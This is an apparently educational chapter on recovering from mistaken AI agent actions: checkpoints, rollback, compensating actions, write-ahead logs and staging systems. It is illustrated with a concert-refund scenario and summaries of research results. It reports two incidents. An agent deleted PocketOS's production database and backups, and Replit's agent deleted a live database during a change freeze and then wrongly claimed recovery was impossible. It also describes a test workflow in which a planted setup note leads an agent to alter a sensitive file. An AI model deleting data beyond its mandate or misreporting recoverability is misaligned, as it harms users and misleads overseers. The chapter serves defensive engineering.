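*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), which keeps only part of what the agent learned after the restore point. An agent that forgets everything after that point may repeat its mistake, while one that remembers everything may act as if the undone changes were still in place.

RIR saves the environment and the conversation before each action. From time to time, or when the agent reports that it is stuck, the same language model reviews the run and decides whether to go back. If so, it picks a restore point by this rule:

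*restore point = the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent*

Going back to an earlier checkpoint would throw away good work. Before restoring, RIR writes notes that survive the restore. They record the goal, how the environment works, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. They leave out the current state, which the agent has to get from the restored checkpoint.

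In the concert run, a useful note would be "both concerts have 200 orders, so check the date". A harmful one would be "the orders are cancelled", because the restore has just made them valid again.

Yu and colleagues tested RIR on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. The table gives the average success rate over the three tests. Reflexion is an older method that writes notes about failures without restoring anything, and GA-Rollback restores earlier states.

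| Model | No recovery method | Reflexion | GA-Rollback | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 76.5% |

With two of the three models, GA-Rollback did worse than no recovery. It rolled back about three times per science task, compared with about once for RIR.

The researchers then tested RIR with parts removed, using DeepSeek-V3 on the science tasks. Without any recovery method, the model succeeded in 67.9% of tasks. Restoring without notes raised this to 69.4%, notes without restoring to 70.5%, and the full method to 76.8%. Restoring the environment therefore helped little unless the agent also had notes on why it had failed.

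These tests measured whether the agent finished its task, and a checkpoint can restore a simulated kitchen completely. In a real run, the agent also needs notes about effects that the restore can't undo. For example, if 120 emails have gone out, restoring a checkpoint won't unsend them, so the agent needs a record that they were sent. The harness can add these notes from its log of outside effects, which is more reliable than depending on the model to keep track.

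### Work that others have done since

Suppose the agent marks Saturday's orders cancelled at 14:01 and the promoter notices at 16:00. In between, her shop has sold 35 tickets for other concerts. If she restores the 14:00 snapshot, the 200 orders become valid again, but the records of the 35 sales disappear, although those buyers have paid. This is the later-writer problem, in which restoring an old copy erases changes other people have made since.

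Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file:

- The first puts back the whole saved file.
- The second puts it back only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit.
- The third is a three-way merge, which compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current file. It removes the agent's change and keeps the others, unless they overlap.

They tried each method in four situations with four versions of the file, which makes 48 observations. All four versions gave the same result every time.

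| Situation | Put back the whole file | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file later. | Restores it | Restores it | Restores it |
| Someone edited another paragraph. | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person to sort out | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Someone edited the same line. | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person to sort out | Leaves the file for a person to sort out |
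| The copy could not be saved beforehand. | Withholds the agent's edit | Withholds the agent's edit | Withholds the agent's edit |

As in the last row, the harness should confirm that it has saved the old state before it lets the agent make a change, and treat the change as irreversible if it hasn't.

Databases allow a more precise undo. Before step 2, the harness saves the number, status and version of each order, 200 short lines in all. The version is a counter that the database increases whenever anyone changes the row. To undo the step, the harness runs this for each saved line:

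```
change the order's status back to the saved status
    where the order number matches
    and the status is still "cancelled"
    and the version is still saved_version + 1
```

The 35 new sales are safe because the command doesn't change them. If box office staff have since changed five of the 200 orders, the versions of those five no longer match, so the harness restores the other 195 and lists the five for a person. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a conditional update of this kind restored the right row and kept a later change to another row. When the row to be restored had itself changed later, the update changed nothing. If the promoter has only a full snapshot, she can load it into a separate database and copy the 200 statuses from there.

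The same problem affects Git. A common way to undo the last commit is to move the branch back by one commit. When a colleague had committed after the agent, this removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file stayed on disk. A guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the newest left both commits in place.

An undo can delete work that someone else did after the agent acted, and comparing the result with the original state can miss this loss. In one test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table. The database then matched its original state, but the other person's row was gone. A test of an undo feature should also check that later work survives.

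In all of these tests, the later changes came after the agent's edit and before the undo began, so Waghmare and Sufi didn't test two programs writing at the same moment. A check followed by a separate write leaves a gap like the one between reading an abort flag and starting a call. The conditional update closes this gap because the database checks and changes each row in a single command.

### What an undo command can leave out

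An undo can also fail to restore everything when nobody else is involved. Git's "soft reset" takes back a commit without changing the files, and in Waghmare and Sufi's ordinary cases it restored everything they measured. It didn't when the agent committed during an unfinished merge of two branches. During a merge, Git keeps a few small files that record the incoming branch and the draft commit message. The agent's commit removed these files, and the soft reset didn't bring them back. The work looks the same as before, but the next commit won't record that it joins two branches.

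The leftover in SQLite was smaller. If a table numbers its rows automatically with the AUTOINCREMENT option, SQLite creates a second, internal table to keep count. Deleting the first table leaves the internal one behind, empty. The empty table does little harm, but the undo isn't exact, and such an action ranks one level below a fully restorable one on the reversibility scale Waghmare and Sufi use.

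Recovery can also depend on which program held the only copy. When the researchers closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved text, Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain input box, but Safari didn't. All three lost text from a formatted editor.

These experiments used small made-up files and databases, and the researchers chose cases likely to cause trouble. The results show which undo commands can fail, but not how often they do.

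### What coding agents save

Most coding agents now have a checkpoint feature, but what it covers varies. The table is based on the makers' documentation: Anthropic's for Claude Code, Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*, Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, Google's *Checkpointing* for Gemini CLI, and a July 2025 copy of Cursor's page.

| Agent | What a checkpoint can restore | What it omits or leaves alone |
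|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files changed with its editing tools, the conversation, or both | Changes by shell commands, most edits by helper agents, linked files, and most outside edits |
| Kiro | Files changed with its editing tools, together with the conversation | Changes by shell commands and MCP tools |
| Cursor | The agent's changes to code | Manual edits |
| Gemini CLI | Project files, the conversation and the tool call that was about to run | The feature is off until the user turns it on. |
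| Replit | Files, settings, the conversation and, if the user selects it, the development database | The production database, which needs a separate restore |

The most important gap is that Claude Code's rewind doesn't undo shell commands, so it won't bring back the event folder if the agent deletes it with the shell tool. Shell commands can also get around harness limits.

Claude Code and Kiro make only one checkpoint per user message. The promoter gives one instruction at the start, so the whole concert run has a single checkpoint, and she can't return to a point between two steps. Claude Code also deletes old file snapshots, by default about 30 days after the session last saved one.

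Kiro's feature has the later-writer problem. If the promoter edits a file by hand after Kiro changes it, restoring the checkpoint erases her edit. Zheng and colleagues also cite a report that undoing one agent's work in Cursor reverted another agent's work.

After a restore, Gemini CLI proposes the saved tool call again, and the user can run, change or ignore it. This works well for file edits, but if the call was a refund that had already gone through, running it again would refund the buyer twice.

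### PocketOS: backups that the agent could reach

A single call deleted PocketOS's database and made its backups inaccessible. The deletion happened on 24 April 2026, when the coding tool Cursor was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Crane said that his company had created the access token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete storage volumes. In his post, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, he added that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deleted its backups.

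Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. Railway also offers tokens limited to one project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab describes what happened to the backups in milder terms than Crane does, saying that the deletion extended to them and made them look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

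Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still hadn't recovered the data, according to his post on Readwise. On 27 April he announced that it had been recovered, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer has set up any. The agent's token gave it access to PocketOS's own backups, but a copy that Crane apparently didn't know about saved the company.

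Another Railway customer later lost a database's contents to an SQL command and asked for the same kind of rescue. In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway replied that the cases were very different. It keeps a snapshot in case someone deletes a whole volume, but the SQL command had emptied the database and left the volume in place. If the concert agent deleted orders with an SQL command, a safeguard against deleting volumes might not help the promoter either.

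### Replit: an agent that was wrong about recovery

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told him that Replit's rollback couldn't restore databases and that it had destroyed every version, according to his posts in LatestLY. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

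The Stack pointed out that Replit had already stated in its quick-start guide that a rollback included database changes. The model had no special knowledge of what the platform could restore, and its claim was a guess presented as fact. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge such a claim. It is better to check the list of snapshots, because an agent can just as easily report a backup that doesn't exist.

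According to Replit's current documentation, a rollback restores the database only if the user selects it, and production databases have a separate restore procedure. Someone who remembers only that Lemkin's rollback worked could run one today and find the data still missing.

### Keeping backups out of reach and testing them

A backup that the agent can delete offers no protection against the agent. Backups should therefore be in a separate account, and the agent's computer should hold no password or token for that account. A rule in the harness isn't enough, as the PocketOS deletion showed. The agent may have permission to create backups, provided it can't delete them or shorten how long the service keeps them.

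Backups also need testing, since they may contain nothing useful. The Railway customer mycal2 spent weeks trying to restore a database (*Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*). Railway eventually found that the data had disappeared before the oldest backup was made, so every backup was of an empty database. It recovered the data another way.

The promoter's programmer could test the backups once a month by loading the newest one into a spare database. The test passes if the number of orders matches the shop's records and a few known orders have the right status and price. To check the files, the programmer could open a contract and a poster from the backup. It is also useful to time the restore, because one that takes nine hours would finish too late if the doors open in three hours.

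## Undo by compensating actions

Restoring a snapshot of the promoter's database won't recover the $50 already refunded to a buyer's card. To offset the refund, she needs a new payment from the buyer. An action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it is called a compensating action, or compensation for short.

### Sagas

The method comes from database research. A transaction that runs for a long time holds on to the resources it uses, and shorter transactions have to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a task into a sequence of short transactions, with other programs free to run theirs in between. They called the sequence a saga. Each step T has a compensating transaction C, and a saga can end in two ways:

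*T1, T2, ..., Tn* (every step completes)

*T1, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C1* (the saga breaks off after step j, and the compensations run in reverse)

The order of compensating actions matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates a folder and then moves the supplier contracts into it, undoing the creation first would delete the contracts too.

Finishing the job is also a valid way to recover. Suppose the agent is correctly refunding 200 people for Friday's cancelled concert, and the payment company goes down after 60 refunds. Running the compensations would charge those 60 people again for a show that isn't happening. The harness should wait and send the other 140 refunds later. Compensation is for when the plan itself was wrong, and a harness can't determine from an error message whether it was.

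### A log written before each action

A programmer who knows the steps in advance can write the compensations into the program in the right order. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the harness has to record them during the run.

```
function act(action):
    entry = {action, its compensation, two new keys, status: "pending"}
    save entry to the log                 # wait until it is on disk
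    result = run_tool(action, first key)
    if result is a success:               entry.status = "done"
    if result proves nothing happened:    entry.status = "no effect"
    save entry and result                 # otherwise it stays "pending"
```

function roll_back(log):
    for each entry in log, newest first:
        if entry.status is "pending":
            look up what happened and correct the status
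        if entry.status is "done":
            run the compensation with the second key
            if that succeeded: entry.status = "compensated"
        if entry.status is still "pending" or "done":
            put entry on a list for a person
        save entry
```

The harness has to write the log entry before it acts because it can crash between the two steps. If it refunds buyer 60 first and crashes before writing the entry, the log shows only 59 refunds. The rollback then skips buyer 60, and nobody has a reason to look for the missing $50. If the harness writes the entry first, as Joshi's rule requires, a crash between the steps leaves a pending entry to check.

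Agent designs differ in when they record what they need to undo a step. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) logs each tool call as pending before running it. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) registers a step's compensating action only after the step has run, passed a check and committed. A crash between the commit and the registration could therefore leave a booking with no registered way to cancel it.

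A compensation prepared before an action can't use anything from the reply to that action. In an example from Perera and colleagues, the agent can cancel a flight only with the confirmation reference the airline sends back, so it can't cancel if the reply gets lost. The example code in Restate's *Rollback on Failures*, a guide to building agents that recover from crashes, avoids this problem. The booking's identifier arrives with the user's request, so the code can add the hotel's cancellation to the undo list before it books the hotel.

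Compensations must be safe to repeat because a rollback can crash too. If the harness charges a buyer $50 and stops before it saves "compensated", the next rollback will charge that buyer again. The second key in the log prevents this if the payment company accepts idempotency keys. A compensation may also run against something that no longer exists, and Restate advises developers to design for that. Reopening an order that is already open does no harm, but charging a buyer who never got a refund takes $50 the buyer doesn't owe, so the rollback looks up pending entries before acting on them.

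An abort flag also blocks a rollback from the log, because once the flag is set, the harness refuses every tool call, including the compensations. The rollback should therefore be a separate run with its own flag, so that the promoter can stop it too.

### The concert run, aborted after 60 refunds

Suppose the agent has picked Saturday's concert by mistake. The promoter stops it after it has marked 200 orders cancelled and refunded 60 buyers a total of $3,000. It has not sent any emails.

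| What the agent did | Compensation | Who has to agree | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled 140 orders without a refund | Reopen the orders. | Only the promoter | Anyone who checked their ticket in the meantime saw it as cancelled. |
| Cancelled 60 orders and refunded them | Reopen the orders. | Only the promoter | Until they pay again, these buyers have a ticket and their money. |
| Refunded $50 to each of 60 buyers | Charge each buyer $50 again. | Each buyer | Both payments stay on the card statement. |

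The harness needs to undo actions in reverse order only when they depend on each other. Chang and Geng keep a graph of these dependencies, and Perera and colleagues rebuild one from the log. The 140 unrefunded orders depend on none of the refunds, so the harness can reopen them at once. In strict newest-first order, it would ask the 60 buyers for money before reopening any order, and all 200 tickets would stay invalid until the last buyer had answered.

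The promoter decides when to reopen the other 60 orders, using a list of buyers that the harness can prepare. Suppose 45 buyers agree to pay again, 10 refuse and 5 never reply. If she reopens each order only after its buyer has paid, she can resell 15 seats, but the five who missed her message may turn up on Saturday and be unable to get in. If she reopens all 60 immediately, everyone gets in and she loses at most $750. That loss may well do her less harm than an argument at the door.

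She also can't undo what the buyers concluded from the refund. Some will have assumed that the show is off and made other plans. Her message asking them to pay again will look like fraud to some. The best she can do is reach an acceptable state rather than restore the original one. Perera and colleagues trace this idea to a 2005 paper by Unruh and colleagues on recovery in agent systems.

### How many agent systems can roll back

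*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 works related to agents that keep memories, permissions or other records between sessions. Only 27, about 6%, provide any way to roll back decisions that depended on those records, while 269 deal with retrieving stored records. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeded after a record became faulty, or what resources it took.

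Ding and colleagues call these counts estimates rather than a census. Many of their searches targeted work on rollback and related controls, so a neutral search would probably have found a smaller share. The share has grown from none of the 2023 works to just under 10% of those from the latest year.

### Who supplies the compensation

Three systems show different answers to this question.

| System | Who supplies the compensation | What starts the rollback |
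|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model writes it together with the workflow. | A separate validation agent rejects a result. |
| STRATUS | An undo agent works back through a stack of executed actions. | A severity score shows that a repair has made things worse. |
| RAC | The developer or the tool's maker names it. If neither has, a language model chooses one. | A tool fails, and neither retries nor an alternative tool helps. |

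In SagaLLM, a person first approves a plan, such as a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne for at most $5,000. The model then generates two agents for each booking, one to make it and one to cancel it, and revises the workflow until it passes a set of checks. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels it and reconsiders the hotel and the train.

STRATUS, by Chen and colleagues, repairs faults in cloud services. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), STRATUS runs each repair as a bounded transaction with a checkpoint, and whether the repair stays depends on the severity score. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) compares this rule to a rollback mechanism. It adds that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds, with little from agents in production.

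The effect of a rule against making things worse depends on what the score counts and where a transaction ends. Suppose the promoter's score is the number of people with neither a valid ticket nor their money. After step 2 it rises from 0 to 200, so the rule would reverse a correct cancellation. If steps 2 and 3 form one transaction, the score is back at 0 by the end and the change stays. But the score is also 0 after the agent has refunded all of Saturday's buyers by mistake, so it can't be used to detect that the agent chose the wrong concert.

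RAC keeps the log and handles rollback in ordinary code outside the model. A tool's maker can note in its MCP description that, for example, `cancel_flight` compensates for `book_flight`, and every agent that uses the tool can then read the note. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative tool, and finally rolls back the whole run, with no option to undo only part of it. If the payment company stayed down after Friday's sixtieth refund, and the harness had a tool for charging cards, RAC could try to charge those 60 buyers for the cancelled show.

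### What the tests measured

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four problems about getting people to a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding on time. They published worked schedules rather than success rates. A compensation in these problems removes an entry from a schedule, and no bookings or payments were involved.

One of the failures Chang and Geng found is still a good reason to keep a log outside the conversation. In the wedding problem, an accident at 1:00 p.m. triples travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1, without SagaLLM, produced a new plan in which a driver leaves for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. A model that plans its own recovery can contradict what has already happened. Chang and Geng claim that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but by their own account OpenAI's o1 also found a workable schedule.

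Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and an ordinary LangGraph agent, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and three runs per task. When the instructions listed every possible failure, nearly every run succeeded and the systems differed mainly in efficiency. On one wedding task, RAC took 15 seconds and SagaLLM took almost 11 minutes. On a Thanksgiving task, SagaLLM ran an average of 137 compensations, while RAC ran none.

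The researchers then added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention.

| Task | LangGraph agent | LangGraph agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily. | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down for good. | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, and the agent must cancel the first two. | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

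RAC did best, but it was weakest on the flight task, the only one that requires the agent to undo several actions that had already succeeded. It ran 15 compensations when two would have been enough. When the researchers repeated the task with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four systems failed in every run.

The comparison with SagaLLM is also shaky. Perera and colleagues couldn't get SagaLLM's published code to work and got no reply from its authors, so they repaired it themselves and partly tested their own reconstruction. They also report conflicting results for RAC on the Thanksgiving task, with three successes out of three in one table and one out of three in another.

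The differences were larger on τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer service benchmark tau-bench. RAC succeeded in 97% to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of business, and the ordinary agent in 45% to 90%. An agent can also succeed by declining a task and leaving no side effects. On telephone support, SagaLLM scored 100% but completed only 2% of the tasks, while RAC completed 99%.

A list of compensations doesn't always improve an agent's ordinary work. Kang and colleagues gave six models a simplified version of SagaLLM's list and tested each on the three τ²-bench businesses. The average score rose in 7 of the 18 combinations and fell in 11. The two models that were best at airline and shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, did worse with the list in all three businesses. The scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so they can't show whether the list prevented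 enough harm to justify the lower scores. *UndoBench* (2026) introduces a benchmark meant to measure task completion and harm prevention separately, with 36 workflows and 36 scenarios in which something fails partway.

### When a compensation fails or does new harm

A compensating action can fail like any other action. In RAC's published pseudocode, the first failed compensation ends the rollback and the user gets an error report. If the first of the promoter's 60 buyers refused to pay, the other 59 would not be contacted and the 200 orders would stay cancelled. A better rollback would continue with the entries that don't depend on the failed one and give the rest to a person. Retrying helps when the payment company is briefly unavailable, but not when a card account is closed.

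Compensations can also do more damage than the original mistake. Perera and colleagues ran SagaLLM without limits on the task where machines break down permanently. It went through ten rounds of replanning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. These were simulated jobs, but the same loop would do serious harm with a tool that charges cards. The log provides a limit, because each entry needs at most one successful compensation. Sixty logged refunds can then lead to at most 60 charges, or $3,000.

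Even a compensation that works may leave a loss, such as a cancellation fee. Kang and colleagues estimate this before the action runs:

*score = confidence in the compensation × (1 − share lost)*

A person sets both numbers for each tool in advance, and a sequence of actions gets the lowest score among its steps. In their tests, the harness blocked any change that scored below 0.80. If the promoter is certain she can ask for the money back but expects a quarter of the buyers to keep it, a refund scores 1 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.75. The harness would block that refund and Friday's correct ones too, because the score doesn't depend on whether the action is right.

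### Compensations that a model invents

A language model that has to find the opposite of `refund_card` may well choose `charge_card`. The amounts cancel out, but a new charge needs the buyer's agreement. SagaLLM checks the compensation code its model writes, but Chang and Geng leave formally verifying it to future work.

There is little evidence on how often models choose compensating actions badly. Perera and colleagues ran seven tasks twice, once with compensations that a person had specified and once with compensations that the model chose, and all runs succeeded. But most of those tasks needed little or no undoing, and the tool sets already included tools made for compensation, so the model only had to match them to the actions they undo.

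A missing compensation may be more dangerous than a wrong one. If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. An email tool has no "unsend" function, so after 120 emails RAC could report a complete rollback while 120 people still believe the concert is cancelled. Perera and colleagues defend this default on the grounds that printing a line of text has no compensating action either, and that raising an error for every such tool would disrupt normal work. They suggest asking the user or a model in doubtful cases, but they haven't tested this.

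The promoter's programmer can avoid the guess by giving every tool one of three labels: "no side effects", "compensate with this tool" or "has side effects, no compensation". If the email tool has the third label, the rollback can list the 120 people who need a correction. Labeling takes a few minutes per tool, and a harness can block unlabeled tools from loading.

### Others who have acted in the meantime

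Each step of a saga takes effect immediately, so other people and programs can act on it before the saga ends. Suppose the promoter's shop puts cancelled seats back on sale, and three of Saturday's seats are sold again before she stops the agent. Reopening all 200 orders would then leave those three seats with two owners each. Chang and Geng promise that agents working at the same time will leave the same result as if they had worked one after another, but a guarantee like this can cover only the agents in the system, not a customer who has just bought a seat.

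The harness can check that a seat is still free before it reopens the order, and leave the three conflicts to a person. A better remedy is to keep others from acting before the cancellation is final. At step 2, the agent can mark the orders "cancellation pending", a status that keeps the shop from reselling the seats. The orders become "cancelled" only once the refunds have gone through. If she stops the run before then, the harness changes the status back, and no seat has been resold.

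The promoter's rule of ten refunds before review also helps here, because it limits how many people a mistaken step reaches, and so how many she has to persuade to reverse it.

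## Holding outside effects back until the plan is checked

The harness can record the refunds and emails the agent asks for and carry them out only after a check, which engineers call staging. If the check finds a mistake, nobody has to compensate for a refund or correct an email, because nothing has been sent.

### A short delay

The simplest form of staging is a delay window. The harness puts each email in a queue and hands it to the mail server after, say, 60 seconds, unless someone cancels it first. The "undo send" button in some email programs works this way, cancelling a message that the program hasn't sent yet. Railway's 48-hour window for undoing a deletion serves the same purpose.

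The window comes off the time that a stop takes:

*effects that get out = rate × (time until the stop − window) + calls in flight*

If the holding window is longer than the time until the stop, no outside effects get out. In the run where the agent refunded Saturday's buyers, the promoter's stop took 31 seconds and 63 refunds went through. A 20-second window would have let through 2 × (31 − 20) + 1 = 23 refunds, and a 60-second window would have let through none.

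This assumes that she can see the refunds while they wait. If she first learns of the problem when a puzzled buyer calls, that buyer's refund has already gone out, and the window hasn't helped her stop it. She also has to be there to step in, because the queue releases everything by default. SoundGate, which holds individual effects for a decision, can refuse them by default instead. Khan tested it with a small watchdog program that refuses any effect still undecided when its time runs out.

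### Prepare, validate, commit or abort

A delay window treats each effect separately, but some mistakes show up only when the effects are combined. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total is €1,600. The agent then cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. If the harness had held both bookings, it could have added up the prices before making either one.

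Staging the whole concert plan takes three phases:

1. **Prepare.** The agent works on a private copy of the order records and the event folder. It marks 200 orders cancelled and deletes 30 files, but only in the copy. When it asks for a refund or an email, the harness writes the request in a list called an outbox, adds an idempotency key and replies "queued".
2. **Validate.** A program compares the copy and the outbox with the promoter's instruction. It checks that every refund belongs to Friday's concert, that no order appears twice, that the total is at most $10,000, and that everyone who gets an email also gets a refund.
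3. **Commit or abort.** If a check fails, the harness throws away the copy and the outbox. If all of them pass, it applies the changes to the real records and starts sending.

If the agent has picked Saturday's concert, the first check catches it, and the promoter has lost only the price of the model's work.

The program that checks the plan must take the concert's date from a source other than the agent. If the agent records the date and wrongly puts Saturday, its refunds for Saturday's concert will match that record and pass the check. Staging does not limit the harm from a bad plan that passes, because all 400 refunds and emails then go out. The promoter's cap of ten refunds before review is therefore still useful when the refunds are released.

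Zhong and colleagues built this kind of private copy into a file system. After the run, the user can commit the changes, abort them or leave them for later, but the agent can't commit or abort them. Users also need to understand the changes before accepting them. The workspace described in *StagedWorkspace* (2026) shows changed lines in text, changed cells in spreadsheets and changed slides in presentations.

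### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) implements the three phases in a program that sits between the harness and the tools. The program runs shell commands on a copy of the workspace, compares the files before and after, and stages the differences, so a deletion by shell command goes through the same check as one by a delete tool.

Cordon also records which earlier results each action depends on. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the staff chat. Each call is routine, and a filter that searches the message for the key can miss it if the summary has encoded or reworded the key. Cordon's record links the message to the summary and the summary to the logs, so a rule can block the message because of where its contents came from.

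The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden effect. They built the workflows by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, and ran them with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Protection | Stopped before commit | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters built from existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

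In one workflow, a setup note included an instruction to run a helper command, which silently added a line to a sensitive configuration file. In another, a cleanup command deleted many files inside a folder that the agent was allowed to change. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files, would allow these deletions, but Cordon counted them while they were staged and found more than its policy permitted.

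Chen and colleagues built both the system and the workflows, and wrote the adapters as their own versions of other people's defences. The perfect score mainly confirms that Cordon catches the faults it was designed for. All 45 workflows were risky, so a program that refused everything would also have scored 45. The results on ordinary work are somewhat reassuring, since the agent succeeded in 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it on a subset of τ-bench, and completed every task either way on a subset of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. But how well a deletion limit works depends on the number somebody chooses. If the promoter's limit were 20 files, Cordon would block the correct deletion of Friday's 30.

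In a separate test of aborting, the researchers scripted five failures in a file workspace, undid each one and checked whether the work could continue. Cordon passed all 15 checks and left no stray changes. Git's restore command passed none, because it left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. A Git reset followed by a clean-up passed 12 and failed where the agent had changed file permissions. These runs used no language model and sent nothing outside, so they tested the private copy but not the outbox.

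In the risky workflows, tasks took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, they took 31.4 seconds, including the wait for an answer, when all approval requests were approved. When requests were denied, tasks took 23.6 seconds because the run ended sooner.

### Atomix

Atomix, the layer Mohammadi and colleagues built between an agent and its tools, separates running a tool from making its effect final. Each tool's programmer gives it a label that determines when it runs.

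| Kind of effect | When the tool runs | If the plan commits | If the plan aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a hotel booking | Immediately | The booking stands. | Atomix cancels it, perhaps for a fee. |
| Bufferable, such as a change to a local file | At commit | Atomix makes the change. | Atomix drops it. |
| Irreversible, such as an email | At commit | Atomix sends it. | Atomix drops it. |

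The agent gets the hotel's real confirmation and can use it in the next step, but for the email it gets only a note that the message is queued.

A plan can also go wrong because another agent is changing the same records. Suppose a buyer has asked to move order 117 from Friday to Saturday, and a first agent is making the change. A second agent reads the orders while 117 still belongs to Friday and queues its refund. Atomix numbers plans in order and keeps a counter, called a frontier, for every record. A plan with number *n* has to meet this condition:

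*for every record that the plan reads or changes: frontier ≥ n*

The program that coordinates the agents raises a record's frontier to *n* only when all lower-numbered work on that record has finished. It must also seal the plan first, so that the agent can't add to it. The second agent's plan therefore waits for the first agent. Atomix then detects that order 117 has changed since the second agent read it, aborts the plan and has the agent retry with the current orders. The buyer keeps a ticket for Saturday and gets no refund. Raising a frontier too early removes this protection. In a test of that mistake, all 200 runs committed in the wrong order.

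To test whether held effects stay held, the researchers aborted a workflow that included sending an email for five different reasons: a failed tool, a parallel plan that lost to another, a record that had changed, a veto from a check, and a timeout. They tested each method on 500 runs in which the email should not have been sent.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
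| Saga with compensating actions | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email labelled wrongly | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails in runs where sending them was right. The zero follows from the design, and two other methods that hold emails back also scored zero. The last row is more useful to a programmer. Refunds are easy to mislabel as reversible, because a new charge can offset one. If the promoter's programmer does this, all 200 refunds go out before any check.

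Atomix's advantage was less clear when tools failed at random. On τ-bench shop tasks with GPT-4.1, each tool call had a 30% chance of an injected fault. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or leftovers, about the same as replaying from a checkpoint, which finished 16. The other six methods finished between zero and two each. The researchers wrote their own versions of all these methods and did not test the commercial products that use them.

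Atomix doesn't check whether a plan is valid. In one test it committed all 22 invalid plans, and it committed none after the researchers added a check before the commit. Without such a check, it would still send the mistaken cancellation emails to Saturday's buyers, though in the correct order.

### What database guarantees can mean for an agent

The word "transaction" in both Cordon and Atomix comes from databases, where transactions have four guarantees known as ACID: atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) restates these guarantees for agents. The table applies the database and agent versions to the concert.

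| Guarantee | Cancelling the orders in a database | The whole concert run |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity: all or nothing | All 200 orders change, or none does. | The harness can discard unsent emails and restore records, but it can't take back an email that has left. |
| Consistency: the result obeys the rules | The database refuses a status that its rules forbid. | Something has to judge whether the result fits the promoter's instruction, and the judgment can be wrong. |
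| Isolation: work in progress doesn't interfere with other work | Nobody sees half the orders cancelled. | Agents can work on separate copies, but a buyer who gets an early email will act on it. |
| Durability: finished work survives a crash | The orders stay cancelled. | A record of what the agent did, and on what evidence, has to survive as well. |

Sun and colleagues define atomicity so that a failed run rolls back or compensates only its "recoverable effects". *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) sets the same limit for groups of agents. Changes to their shared records commit together, but emails and payments go out one by one while the agents work, and aborting the commit doesn't retract them.

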